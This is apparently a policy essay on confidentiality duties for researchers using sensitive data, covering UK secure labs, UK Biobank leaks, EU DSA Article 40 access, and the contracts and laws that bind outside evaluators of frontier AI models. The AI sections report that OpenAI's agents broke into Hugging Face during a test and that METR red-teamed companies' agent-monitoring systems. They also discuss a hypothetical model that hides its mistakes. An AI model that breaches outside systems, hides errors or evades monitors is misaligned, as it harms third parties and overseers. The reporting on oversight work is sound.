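The most detailed work on researchers' behaviour comes from Felix Ritchie, an economist who set up a secure data lab at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), and his co-authors. Ritchie and Welpton's 2014 working paper, *Addressing the human factor in data access*, claims that there was no evidence of malicious misuse by accredited researchers in fifty years. It does report regular accidents, and researchers who deliberately broke procedures to make their work easier. Desai and Ritchie's earlier *Effective researcher management* traced most deliberate misuse to frustration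 with rules that researchers didn't understand.

Ritchie and Welpton blame what they call the policing model, in which a custodian lists the rules and penalties and then checks for compliance. This model appeals to cautious officials because they don't have to know anything about the research, and because the researcher is clearly to blame if something goes wrong.

The ONS lab opened in 2003 and dropped this approach within its first year, because the compulsory security training was antagonising researchers. The UK Data Service's Secure Lab, which opened in 2011, never used it. Staff at both labs told researchers that mistakes were likely, rewarded those who owned up, and admitted that they couldn't watch everyone all the time. Ritchie and Welpton report that researchers began to police themselves and occasionally reported each other for minor infringements. They also say the labs cost between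 a tenth and a third as much to run as comparable facilities abroad.

The cost comparison comes from private conversations with managers, and much of the other evidence is anecdotal. Ritchie and Welpton have no comparison group of similar researchers who received the older training, and they helped develop the approach they are assessing. Files couldn't leave either lab, so researchers had few chances to leak much, whatever they thought of the rules.

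Their approach also relies on a threat, but it replaces the fear of prison with the fear of losing data and angering colleagues. The Secure Lab's training warned researchers that one person's abuse could lead to hundreds of others losing access, and Ritchie and Welpton expect colleagues in a small field to find out who was responsible. This fits Nagin's point about informal consequences rather well.

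### A course that leaves out the prison terms

In 2017 ONS commissioned Elizabeth Green and Ritchie to design the Safe Researcher Training that British researchers must now pass. *Using Pedagogical and Psychological Insights to Train Analysts Using Confidential Data* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) describes how it works. Trainees argue over quiz questions with several defensible answers, put themselves in the data owner's position, and sort fictional colleagues into those they would and wouldn't trust with confidential data.

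The course doesn't go through the laws and penalties in detail. In *Teaching researchers about data protection law*, Green, Ritchie and Tilbrook argue that doing so implies researchers aren't trusted, which undermines the cooperation the course tries to build. They also think that criminal sanctions are "not seen as credible", because researchers know of no successful prosecutions and don't think of themselves as criminals. So the course stresses reputation, funding, employability and access to data instead.

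About 5% of trainees fail the test they take straight after the course, and that rate has hardly changed since the course began. But the test doesn't measure how researchers behave when they use the data two years later, and Green and Ritchie acknowledge that no organisation providing data services collected formal data on whether users complied. Their best evidence comes from a project team of about fifteen people whom they trained in the same way. Three years later, the team remembered almost none of the specifics but still held and promoted the attitudes they had been taught. If that is typical, most researchers who have attended a lecture on penalties will not remember the maximum sentence.

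The case against threatening researchers with penalties is weaker than Green and Ritchie suggest. They argue that academics are motivated by interest in their work and so don't respond much to fines or prison, but the 2015 paper they cite for this motivation is about elderly Koreans learning English. Even if academics are motivated by interest, they may also be afraid of losing the chance to do their work.

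Data holders also have a reasonable argument for teaching the law, because a researcher who has heard it can't easily plead ignorance. A British prosecutor could show that the economist had learned not to discuss unreleased results, but would find it harder to show that she knew doing so was a crime. The simplest compromise may be to have each researcher sign a single page on the law, separate from the course.

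### The UK Biobank cases

Ritchie and Welpton made their fifty-year claim in 2014, and it now has to be weighed against the listing of UK Biobank's health records for sale in China in April 2026. The Whistler's *UK Biobank Breach Exposes 500,000 Records On Alibaba* reports that the British minister Ian Murray described the incident as misuse by authorised users of data they had been allowed to download. UK Biobank approves researchers by contract, so the case doesn't directly contradict a claim about accredited users of official statistics. But the people involved had been vetted, and they or someone close to them saw a chance to profit.

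Accidental disclosures had been more common. Geekweek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*, a Polish account of a *Guardian* investigation, reported that researchers had posted Biobank data on the code-sharing site GitHub by mistake. Journals and funders increasingly require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers uploaded data along with it. One file held hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. UK Biobank sent about 80 formal removal requests between July and December 2025.

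Green and Ritchie, in *The UK Biobank breach shows the need for data management training*, blame the system more than they blame a few irresponsible researchers. Academics learn a lot about research ethics but little about handling data, and their careers reward openness. Until recently they could also download participants' records to their own machines. Researchers are rewarded for publishing code as soon as their next paper comes out, but they may never be penalised for including the wrong file. A longer prison sentence would hardly change that, but an automatic check on uploads might.

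Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, similarly argues that reviewing researchers before they get access isn't enough, and that custodians should keep overseeing data use afterwards, with audit logs tied to institutional responsibility. UK Biobank appears to have accepted much of this. A Chinese news report published by Caixin in November, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), said the biobank would reopen in phases, vet researchers and institutions more thoroughly, and strengthen its monitoring and its punishment of violations.

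### The other audiences for a penalty

A penalty may be worth having even if it doesn't change researchers' behaviour, because it may persuade people to supply data. Experiments suggest that promises of confidentiality help a little. In 1979 the US National Research Council published a study in which the Census Bureau gave households different assurances. The refusal rate was 1.8% among households promised permanent confidentiality and 2.8% among those told that other agencies and the public might see their answers. The second rate is over 50% higher, but the difference is only one household in a hundred.

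In 1992 Eleanor Singer and colleagues reported that elaborate assurances of confidentiality could make people less willing to take part, apparently because they expected more sensitive questions. Both experiments varied the promise but not the penalty for breaking it, so they don't show whether five years in prison reassures people more than a fine would.

A criminal penalty for researchers may also protect the officials who hold data from blame for sharing it. Green and Ritchie say that the legal part of traditional training largely reassures data holders and has no practical value. But that reassurance has practical value if it leads officials to release data they would otherwise have withheld.

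The evidence is mixed. Australia's heavy penalties seem to have made officials more cautious, but they applied to officials as well as recipients. Penalties that apply only to recipients should cause less of this caution. Custodians may also come to trust a service without the threat of heavy penalties. In a 2012 presentation, *Incentive-Compatibility in Data Security*, Welpton and Ritchie report that the number of data owners supplying the Secure Lab's service rose from two to six in a year. The service was new, though, so it would probably have grown anyway.

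Penalties could also put researchers off. The antagonism in the early ONS training suggests some deterrent effect, but thousands of people have obtained UK accreditation despite the possible prison sentence, and months of waiting for approval are probably a bigger obstacle. The more serious risk is that a researcher who has made a mistake hides it. The economist who emailed the wrong spreadsheet has probably committed no crime in most countries, but she may not know that. If she remembers only the words "five years in prison", she has a reason to delete the email and tell no one. Custodians could reduce this risk by promising not to refer honest mistakes to prosecutors when researchers report them promptly.

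### Whether an unused penalty is useless

The simplest argument against criminal penalties is that prosecutors don't seem to use them on researchers, so researchers have no reason to fear them. Nagin's findings support part of this argument. If researchers believe the chance of prosecution is close to zero, raising the maximum sentence from two years to five will make almost no difference.

Defenders of the criminal penalties reply that these make lesser sanctions more effective. A researcher may accept a suspension and hand over her laptop because the custodian could otherwise refer her case to a prosecutor. A university may also respond faster to a possible crime than to a broken rule. Both effects seem plausible, but a custodian can impose lesser sanctions without relying on a criminal offence, as UK Biobank did when it suspended three institutions under its contracts alone.

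A better argument for the criminal penalty is that it can still deter people who no longer need access to the data. Suppose the economist leaves her university for a job at a cement company and will never use official data again. A one-year suspension would no longer affect her, and her old dean has no power over her. Her new employer would value what she remembers about its rivals, and nobody outside the company would see her pass it on. In the invented example, her expected penalty falls from 38 days to the 1.8 days in prison, plus whatever a conviction would do to her new career. That is a weak deterrent, but without the criminal law she would face at most a civil claim.

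This is a reason to keep an offence that continues to apply after a researcher leaves, as the US census law does. It is a weak reason for a five-year maximum, since a conviction with a one-year sentence would do most of the same damage to her career. A custodian that wants more deterrence would do better to spend money on access logs and checking results.

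## Can a statute give vetted researchers access to a private company's data?

A statute can require a company to give vetted researchers access to its data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires the largest online platforms to give data to researchers vetted by a national regulator. The procedure for obtaining internal data opened in October 2025. Seven months later, no researcher had received any, according to a European Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026).

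The statutes described so far let an agency share records it already holds, and the agency can usually refuse. Under Article 40 of the DSA, a company holds the records and must hand them over when the regulator issues a request. The company is also the subject of the research, so unlike a statistical office, it has a motive to obstruct. Before the DSA, researchers depended on whatever data platforms volunteered, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

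The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to data. For data anyone can see on the site, such as public posts, researchers apply to the platform itself under Article 40(12). For internal data, such as a log of what the platform recommended to each user, they apply to a regulator under Article 40(4). The regulator gives successful applicants the status of vetted researcher.

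### Who can become a vetted researcher

Article 40(4), as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, grants access for the "sole purpose" of research on systemic risks in the EU, including how well platforms reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to minors and interference with elections, but not high cement prices. Suppose the economist instead wants to find out whether a video app steers teenage girls towards extreme dieting videos.

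Article 40(8) sets the conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, spells out the evidence:

- She belongs to a research organisation such as a university, and can prove it with an employment contract or something similar.
- She declares that she is independent of commercial interests relevant to the project.
- She discloses who is paying for the project and how much, including grants she has applied for but not yet won.
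- She shows that she can keep the data secure and confidential, for instance with a letter from her university about its facilities.
- She explains why she needs these data, for this long, and how the results will help people understand or reduce a systemic risk.
- She commits to publishing the results free of charge.

Eurostat approves an institution before its researchers can apply. Here, each researcher only has to show that she belongs to an institution, and her status covers a single project.

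The delegated act's examples of data that a vetted researcher can request include records of what users saw, the data behind recommendations, advertising prices, and the results of tests platforms ran on features before launching them. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers may also request data the catalogues don't list.

### From the application to the data

The economist applies through the Commission's online portal. Her application is decided by the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base. That country is often Ireland, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025). If the platform is based in Ireland and she works in Munich, she can apply through the German coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards her application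 to Dublin.

If the researcher qualifies, the Irish coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request, a formal order that sets the start and end dates and the conditions of access. The coordinator can let her download the data or require her to use a secure system that logs what she does. It publishes a summary of each request so that other researchers can see what data is available.

| Step | Time limit |
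| --- | --- |
| Coordinator decides whether to send a reasoned request | 80 working days, longer if it gives reasons |
| Platform asks the coordinator to change the request | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the change | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

If every step uses its full time, the process takes nearly eight months, before any extension or lawsuit.

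### How the law treats trade secrets

A platform can ask for changes on only two grounds. It can claim that it doesn't have the data, for instance because they never existed or because users' messages are encrypted. Or it can claim that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case, it must propose another way to give the researcher what she needs.

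Suppose the video app objects that the economist's data would reveal how its recommendation system weighs a viewer's past behaviour, which a rival could copy. The coordinator has to consider whether the app has supported this claim with evidence, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access already prevent it. According to the delegated act's preamble, commercial considerations should not lead to automatic refusal, though they can justify tighter conditions. The coordinator would therefore probably approve the study but require the economist to use a secure system instead of downloading the data, or to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

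This seems a sensible way to handle trade secrets, since companies usually fear that a rival will get the information, and the economist isn't a rival. But the company knows far more than the regulator about what a rival could infer from a dataset. The coordinator can consult independent experts, though they would need to understand the company's systems quite well to contradict it.

If the app still disagrees, it can ask for mediation. The coordinator doesn't have to take part, the app pays the whole cost, and the coordinator's decision stands if they reach no agreement. The app can also go to court at any stage. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a client note from the Irish law firm Matheson, advises that a platform that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to appeal as soon as the request arrives, because the time limits are tight.

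The delegated act also stops platforms from imposing their own rules on storing or deleting data, or on which standard analytical tools a researcher may use, if those rules could hinder the research and aren't mentioned in the request. It has no similar ban on clauses that would let a platform review her paper before publication. Her commitment to publish gives the coordinator a good reason to strike out such a clause, if the coordinator notices it. Confining her to a system that the platform runs raises a similar worry, because the company could work out from the logs what she suspects.

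### What a researcher risks

Neither Article 40 nor the delegated act makes it a crime for a researcher to leak data. Section 187 of Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (Law Reform Commission, 2009), which sets out how the Irish regulator approves researchers, also creates no offence for them. General criminal law still applies. In Germany, for example, someone who discloses a company's trade secret for gain can go to prison.

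The coordinator can end a researcher's access if she no longer meets the conditions, after giving her a chance to respond. Any nondisclosure agreement binds her as a contract. If she leaks information about users, the authorities can also fine the responsible organisation, usually her university, up to €20 million under data protection law, and the users can claim compensation.

If the economist tells a seminar that, in an internal test, dieting videos kept teenage girls on the app 8% longer, the company can sue her for its own loss. It both holds the data and owns the secret, and it has a contract to sue on, which the cement maker did not. That is a good reason to think contracts work better for company data than for census data. The users, who have no contract with her, have to rely on data protection law.

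If she instead emailed a colleague a spreadsheet with a hidden column, she would probably break the contract, and the coordinator might see the mistake as evidence that she can't keep data confidential.

After the study ends, a vetted researcher has no access to lose, but the company's contract could still deter her from leaking data if its terms last long enough. No one can yet judge whether the lack of a criminal offence matters in practice, because as of May 2026 no vetted researcher had held any data to leak.

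### Forty-nine applications

The non-profit AlgorithmWatch filed one of the earliest requests in October 2025. The group explained in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that it wanted to know how far Google's AI-written summaries divert readers from news sites.

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, and were still assessing them. An application filed on the opening day should have had an answer by about the end of February. So either the coordinators extended their deadlines, or most applications arrived later or incomplete. Matheson's note, written after February 2026, mentions a report that the Irish regulator had rejected one application, and says the regulator had not yet sent any platform a request.

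Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in September, in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access. This conflicts with the official account from May, and AlgorithmWatch itself described only a request. A coordinator could have approved the request over the summer, but there seems to be no announcement of an approval.

Regulators are still introducing the scheme to researchers. Slovenia's regulator planned an information session for 2 December 2026 (Hunsky, 2026, *AKOS*). New procedures tend to be slow at first, and 49 applications in seven months is a reasonable start. But a researcher deciding in mid-2026 whether to build a doctoral thesis on Article 40(4) would have had no successful case to learn from.

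### Where platforms do the vetting

The route to public data has applied since 2023 and has a longer record, most of it about X, formerly Twitter. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) cites the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. X turned down applicants who couldn't prove that their data would serve only research on systemic risks. According to the article *Digital Services Act* in the German outlet Netzpolitik, the Commission compared this to asking someone to prove that flour, butter and eggs can make only one cake. The Commission also ruled that taking more than two months over an application is undue delay, and that platforms can't use their terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping public pages.

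In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, point out that X offered researchers roughly what any customer could buy for $5,000 a month. If X resisted sharing data it was already selling, platforms will probably resist sharing internal test results even more.

The sanction took a long time to work. The Commission issued its preliminary findings in July 2024 and accepted X's remedial plan on 15 July 2026. X then had six months to carry out the plan, so researchers may wait until January 2027, two and a half years after the findings. X promised free access, faster decisions and terms that allow scraping. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps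 in compliance*, and an outside auditor will check the results. In *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, Samuel (2026) suspects that X may have offered the remedies only to avoid daily penalties.

Researchers got a faster result in court. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a research group, free access to public data until the end of June, in time to study Hungary's elections. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the court recognised a right that researchers can enforce themselves, in the country where they work. Democracy Reporting International had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue. The ruling covers only public data. Under Article 40(4) the coordinator must act first, so a slow regulator can delay a researcher even if the platform is willing.

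About three quarters of researchers' tracked applications to X failed, while TikTok approved about three quarters of its tracked applications, according to conference notes on Snurblog, the blog of the media scholar Axel Bruns. The tracker relies on researchers reporting their own results, so the exact shares may be off, but the gap is large. When a scheme leaves vetting to the company, access depends heavily on the company's attitude, which is a strong argument for letting a regulator decide on access to internal data.

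### Objections from both sides

Platforms have a commercial reason to guard even data that looks harmless. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that platforms have been closing off access to stop rival AI developers from training on their content. The conditions on affiliation and commercial independence address much of this concern, since an AI company couldn't apply in its own name, but they protect less against a researcher who later takes a job at one. Matheson complains that the process is complex, because a single request can involve the researcher, her university, an expert, a mediator, the regulator and the company, under several laws at once.

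Researchers object that platforms ask for more information than the law requires, and that the law leaves too much undefined. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that because neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", platforms can read the word to mean only ready-made sets of anonymous totals. The economist couldn't do her study with those, because a table of average viewing times can't show whether the app sent a particular girl from one dieting video to the next. The delegated act's examples of data include individual viewing histories, which should help the economist if a platform reads the word this way.

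An advocacy group that does occasional studies may not count as a research organisation, in which case it can't use the vetted route. It can still ask for public data, because Article 40(12) also covers people who work for non-profit bodies.

### Article 40 reaches ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, because the chatbot can search the web. The Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include researcher access, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Ireland's regulator will help supervise. If OpenAI refuses a valid request for access, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine"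 In The EU*.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT a researcher could study. OpenAI counted 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but people often use the chatbot without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the ordinary chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the Commission agrees, a vetted researcher could presumably request chat data too.

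Even on a generous reading, Article 40(4) entitles researchers only to data, not to the system that produced them. The economist could ask for the results of OpenAI's tests on how its search function answers teenagers' questions about dieting, but she could not insist on running her own tests on an unreleased model. Article 40(3), whose text appears in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, lets regulators demand an explanation of how a company designed and tested its algorithms but gives researchers no such power.

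## What binds outside evaluators of frontier AI models to confidentiality now?

Most outside evaluators are bound only by contracts with the AI companies. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and private companies hold nearly all of them. A company doesn't need statutory permission to let an outsider test its model, so it can ask her to sign a nondisclosure agreement. As of late 2026, no law appears to give private evaluators anything like sworn status, or to create an offence specifically for evaluators who leak. The staff of government testing institutes do have statutory duties of confidentiality, under laws much older than frontier AI.

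The company that holds the information is also the subject of the research, as with platform data in the EU. A clause that protects its trade secrets can also let it decide what the public learns about its models' dangers. Evaluators and companies have therefore argued mostly about who may publish what, and very little about penalties.

### What an evaluator signs

OpenAI requires its outside assessors to sign nondisclosure agreements, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its contracts with them. Confidential information includes unreleased models and their outputs, the assessor's own work, and the terms of the agreement itself. An assessor may publish non-commercial research based on the work, but only after OpenAI reviews the text and approves it in writing.

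Suppose an evaluator at a non-profit finds that an unreleased OpenAI model hides its mistakes from users. Because the model isn't public, her finding counts as OpenAI's confidential information, and she needs permission to publish it. After the model's release, one of the excerpts allows her to publish results from the public version. But that version may behave differently, since companies often change a model between testing and release.

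Under the same excerpt, her duty ends two years after she received the information, whereas a sworn census researcher's duty lasts for life. However, she must keep a trade secret for as long as it remains one.

The contract also lets her disclose information under a court order if she tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. That provision could soon matter. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of the company's AI systems. A court could presumably order an evaluator to hand over her notes, because her contract can't protect them the way US census law protects a survey form.

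### What a company can do about a leak

If the evaluator tells a workshop how much computing power OpenAI used to train the model, OpenAI can sue for breach of contract. If the figure is a trade secret, OpenAI can also sue under trade secret law. Trade secret theft is a federal crime with a sentence of up to ten years in prison, but a prosecutor must prove that the evaluator meant to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, and that she intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. Selling the figure to a rival would probably meet that test, but a careless remark would not.

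US law also protects an outside evaluator from trade secret claims if she reports a suspected violation of the law, in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer. This may not cover a report that a model hides its mistakes, because that behavior may not be illegal.

The company can also cut off her whole organisation's access the same day, as a statistical office can.

### How METR guards what it knows

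METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for several companies, holds information that could do real harm if it leaked. In 2026 its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. They later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's, with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR reports finding new vulnerabilities in both.

METR sets its own confidentiality precautions, according to its account of the policy (METR, 2026). It sorts information into six levels, the lowest public and the highest restricted to a single project team. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the people evaluating the model can see its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. Under the policy, they should not confirm that METR *lacks* access to a model, since a listener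 could work out by elimination which models it does have. They should also avoid betting on public prediction markets about topics on which they may have inside information.

METR praises staff who handle secrets carefully, and it logs and reviews slips and near-misses. Ritchie and Welpton favoured a similar approach for British data labs. In August 2026, METR disclosed that someone had stolen a key to publicly available models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

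### Six days inside OpenAI

The terms of one investigation show how much a company can control without a formal veto. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR, investigate on its premises for six days in total.

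METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI chose the dates to examine. The investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or OpenAI's own investigation. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

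OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms in general, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They paraphrased some of the rest. The public report opens with a statement that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

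That statement is useful because readers can tell whether the investigators think a redaction matters, but it depends on the investigators' willingness to complain. METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that worry about discouraging future invitations influenced some of its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A statistical office's threat to cut off a researcher protects the people in the data, but the same threat from an AI company may also soften criticism of the company.

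METR has accepted similar conditions elsewhere. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR gave each participating developer a private report, and the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read Anthropic's unredacted assessment and could comment on the redactions as well as the argument.

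### Employee-like access, but no employee status

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, both companies had sought significant control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish, although a source said that Anthropic later became more open.

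Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

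Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier.
- Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- Those in the third tier, such as METR, have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

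This resembles the way statistical offices give more access to researchers they trust more, except that the company decides who moves up.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models work against their developers' controls. Transluce agreed to a six-week on-site pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

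Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its case. Under a further condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

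Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring tool for a week. If the logs show this, Apollo can report it. If they don't, OpenAI can decline to attest to it, and Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would avoid much of this problem.

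Mowshowitz, an AI policy blogger, welcomes the pilot but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He seems right based on the published terms, which let each assessor see only what it needs to answer its agreed questions.

Business ties can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Such business gives an evaluator another reason not to dispute a redaction, because it could lose its other contracts.

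These evaluators do not legally become employees, whereas sworn researchers at the Census Bureau effectively do. The evaluators therefore don't face criminal liability for ordinary leaks, but they may also lack some legal protection. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees of AI companies who report serious dangers, but it probably doesn't cover METR's staff when they work inside Anthropic, because their employer is METR.

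### Government testers have older secrecy laws

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test companies' models, and OpenAI lists both as partners. Companies give them access voluntarily, but criminal law applies to the testers.

AISI belongs to a government department, so its staff are civil servants. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers them and government contractors. It protects information on security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime, and the maximum sentence for disclosure is two years in prison. The computing-power figure would probably fall outside all four categories. But an AISI tester who revealed how to get a model to write malware might commit the Act's crime offence, which covers disclosures likely to lead to someone else breaking the law.

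The Act also punishes carelessness with documents that it would be a crime to disclose. A tester who left a printout of the malware method on a train could face up to three months in prison. If a tester disclosed an ordinary trade secret, the institute could only dismiss them and the company could only sue. Passing the secret to a foreign power, however, is a crime under the National Security Act 2023, punishable by up to 14 years in prison.

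CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of Title 18, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets and similar business information learned at work, unless the law authorises it. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine, and a convicted employee loses their job. A federal appeals court held in 1989 that the employee must know the information is confidential, though the Act itself doesn't say what an employee must know or intend for a disclosure to be a crime.

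A CAISI employee who mentioned the computing-power figure at the workshop could go to prison, while the worst likely outcome if a METR employee did so is a lawsuit and the end of METR's access.

The Trade Secrets Act generally doesn't cover contractors, but it does cover staff whom an agency borrows from universities and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which treats them as federal employees for this purpose. This is the closest thing in current US law to sworn status for AI evaluators. CAISI could already use it to bring in an academic, but the academic would be doing CAISI's work and would see only what companies had agreed to show CAISI.

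### The EU can appoint experts and demand access

The EU AI Act is the strongest of the current laws on access. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the documents it has requested aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to start on 2 August 2026.

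The experts must have relevant expertise and be independent of any AI provider. The Commission appoints them for a task, so their appointment isn't a general accreditation that an evaluator could use at other companies.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep information confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that are strictly necessary. But the Act sets no penalty for an expert who leaks. The EU's treaties bind Commission officials to professional secrecy even after they leave, and the Commission can discipline them. An outside expert's punishment depends on her contract and on national law, much as it does for a researcher who uses Eurostat's data.

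The Act does less for private evaluators. The code of practice that accompanies it says companies should give outside evaluators appropriate access, but it doesn't define "appropriate access".

### State laws regulate auditors' independence, not their secrecy

California was the first US state to regulate who may audit AI systems, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with a state agency from January 1, 2029, if they assess controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of Independent Verification Organizations with a government credential.

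These laws accredit organisations, so SB 813 is the nearest American equivalent to Australia's accredited users. An auditor must not have a conflict of interest or review its own work, and it can't assign anyone who was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit in the past 12 months. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

Mondaq's summary lists no duty of secrecy and no offence for an auditor who leaks, so the auditor's contract probably still governs confidentiality. The laws also don't require companies to hire an auditor, though an audit can help reduce a company's liability. An executive order of September 18 brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier AI companies. Such verifiers would see far more trade secrets than an auditor who reads compliance documents, so the lack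 of a secrecy rule would matter much more.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*, a summary by a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. New York opened a registration portal in November 2026, but it is for developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has also set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems. Neither account mentions secrecy rules for Illinois's auditors or the centre's staff. Penalties under New York's law, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to companies.

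AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's report on all three states, describes their laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws' focus on making companies publish more helps explain why they contain little about outsiders' duty of confidentiality.

Nothing passed at the federal level between October and late November 2026 seems to have filled this gap. Several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, but Tam reports that none had become law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, commits each to working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and contains no penalties or certification process. The accord also doesn't identify the auditors or create a secrecy offence.

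### Who can see what, and who can publish it

| Who gets access | What binds them | Sanction for a leak | Who may publish what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
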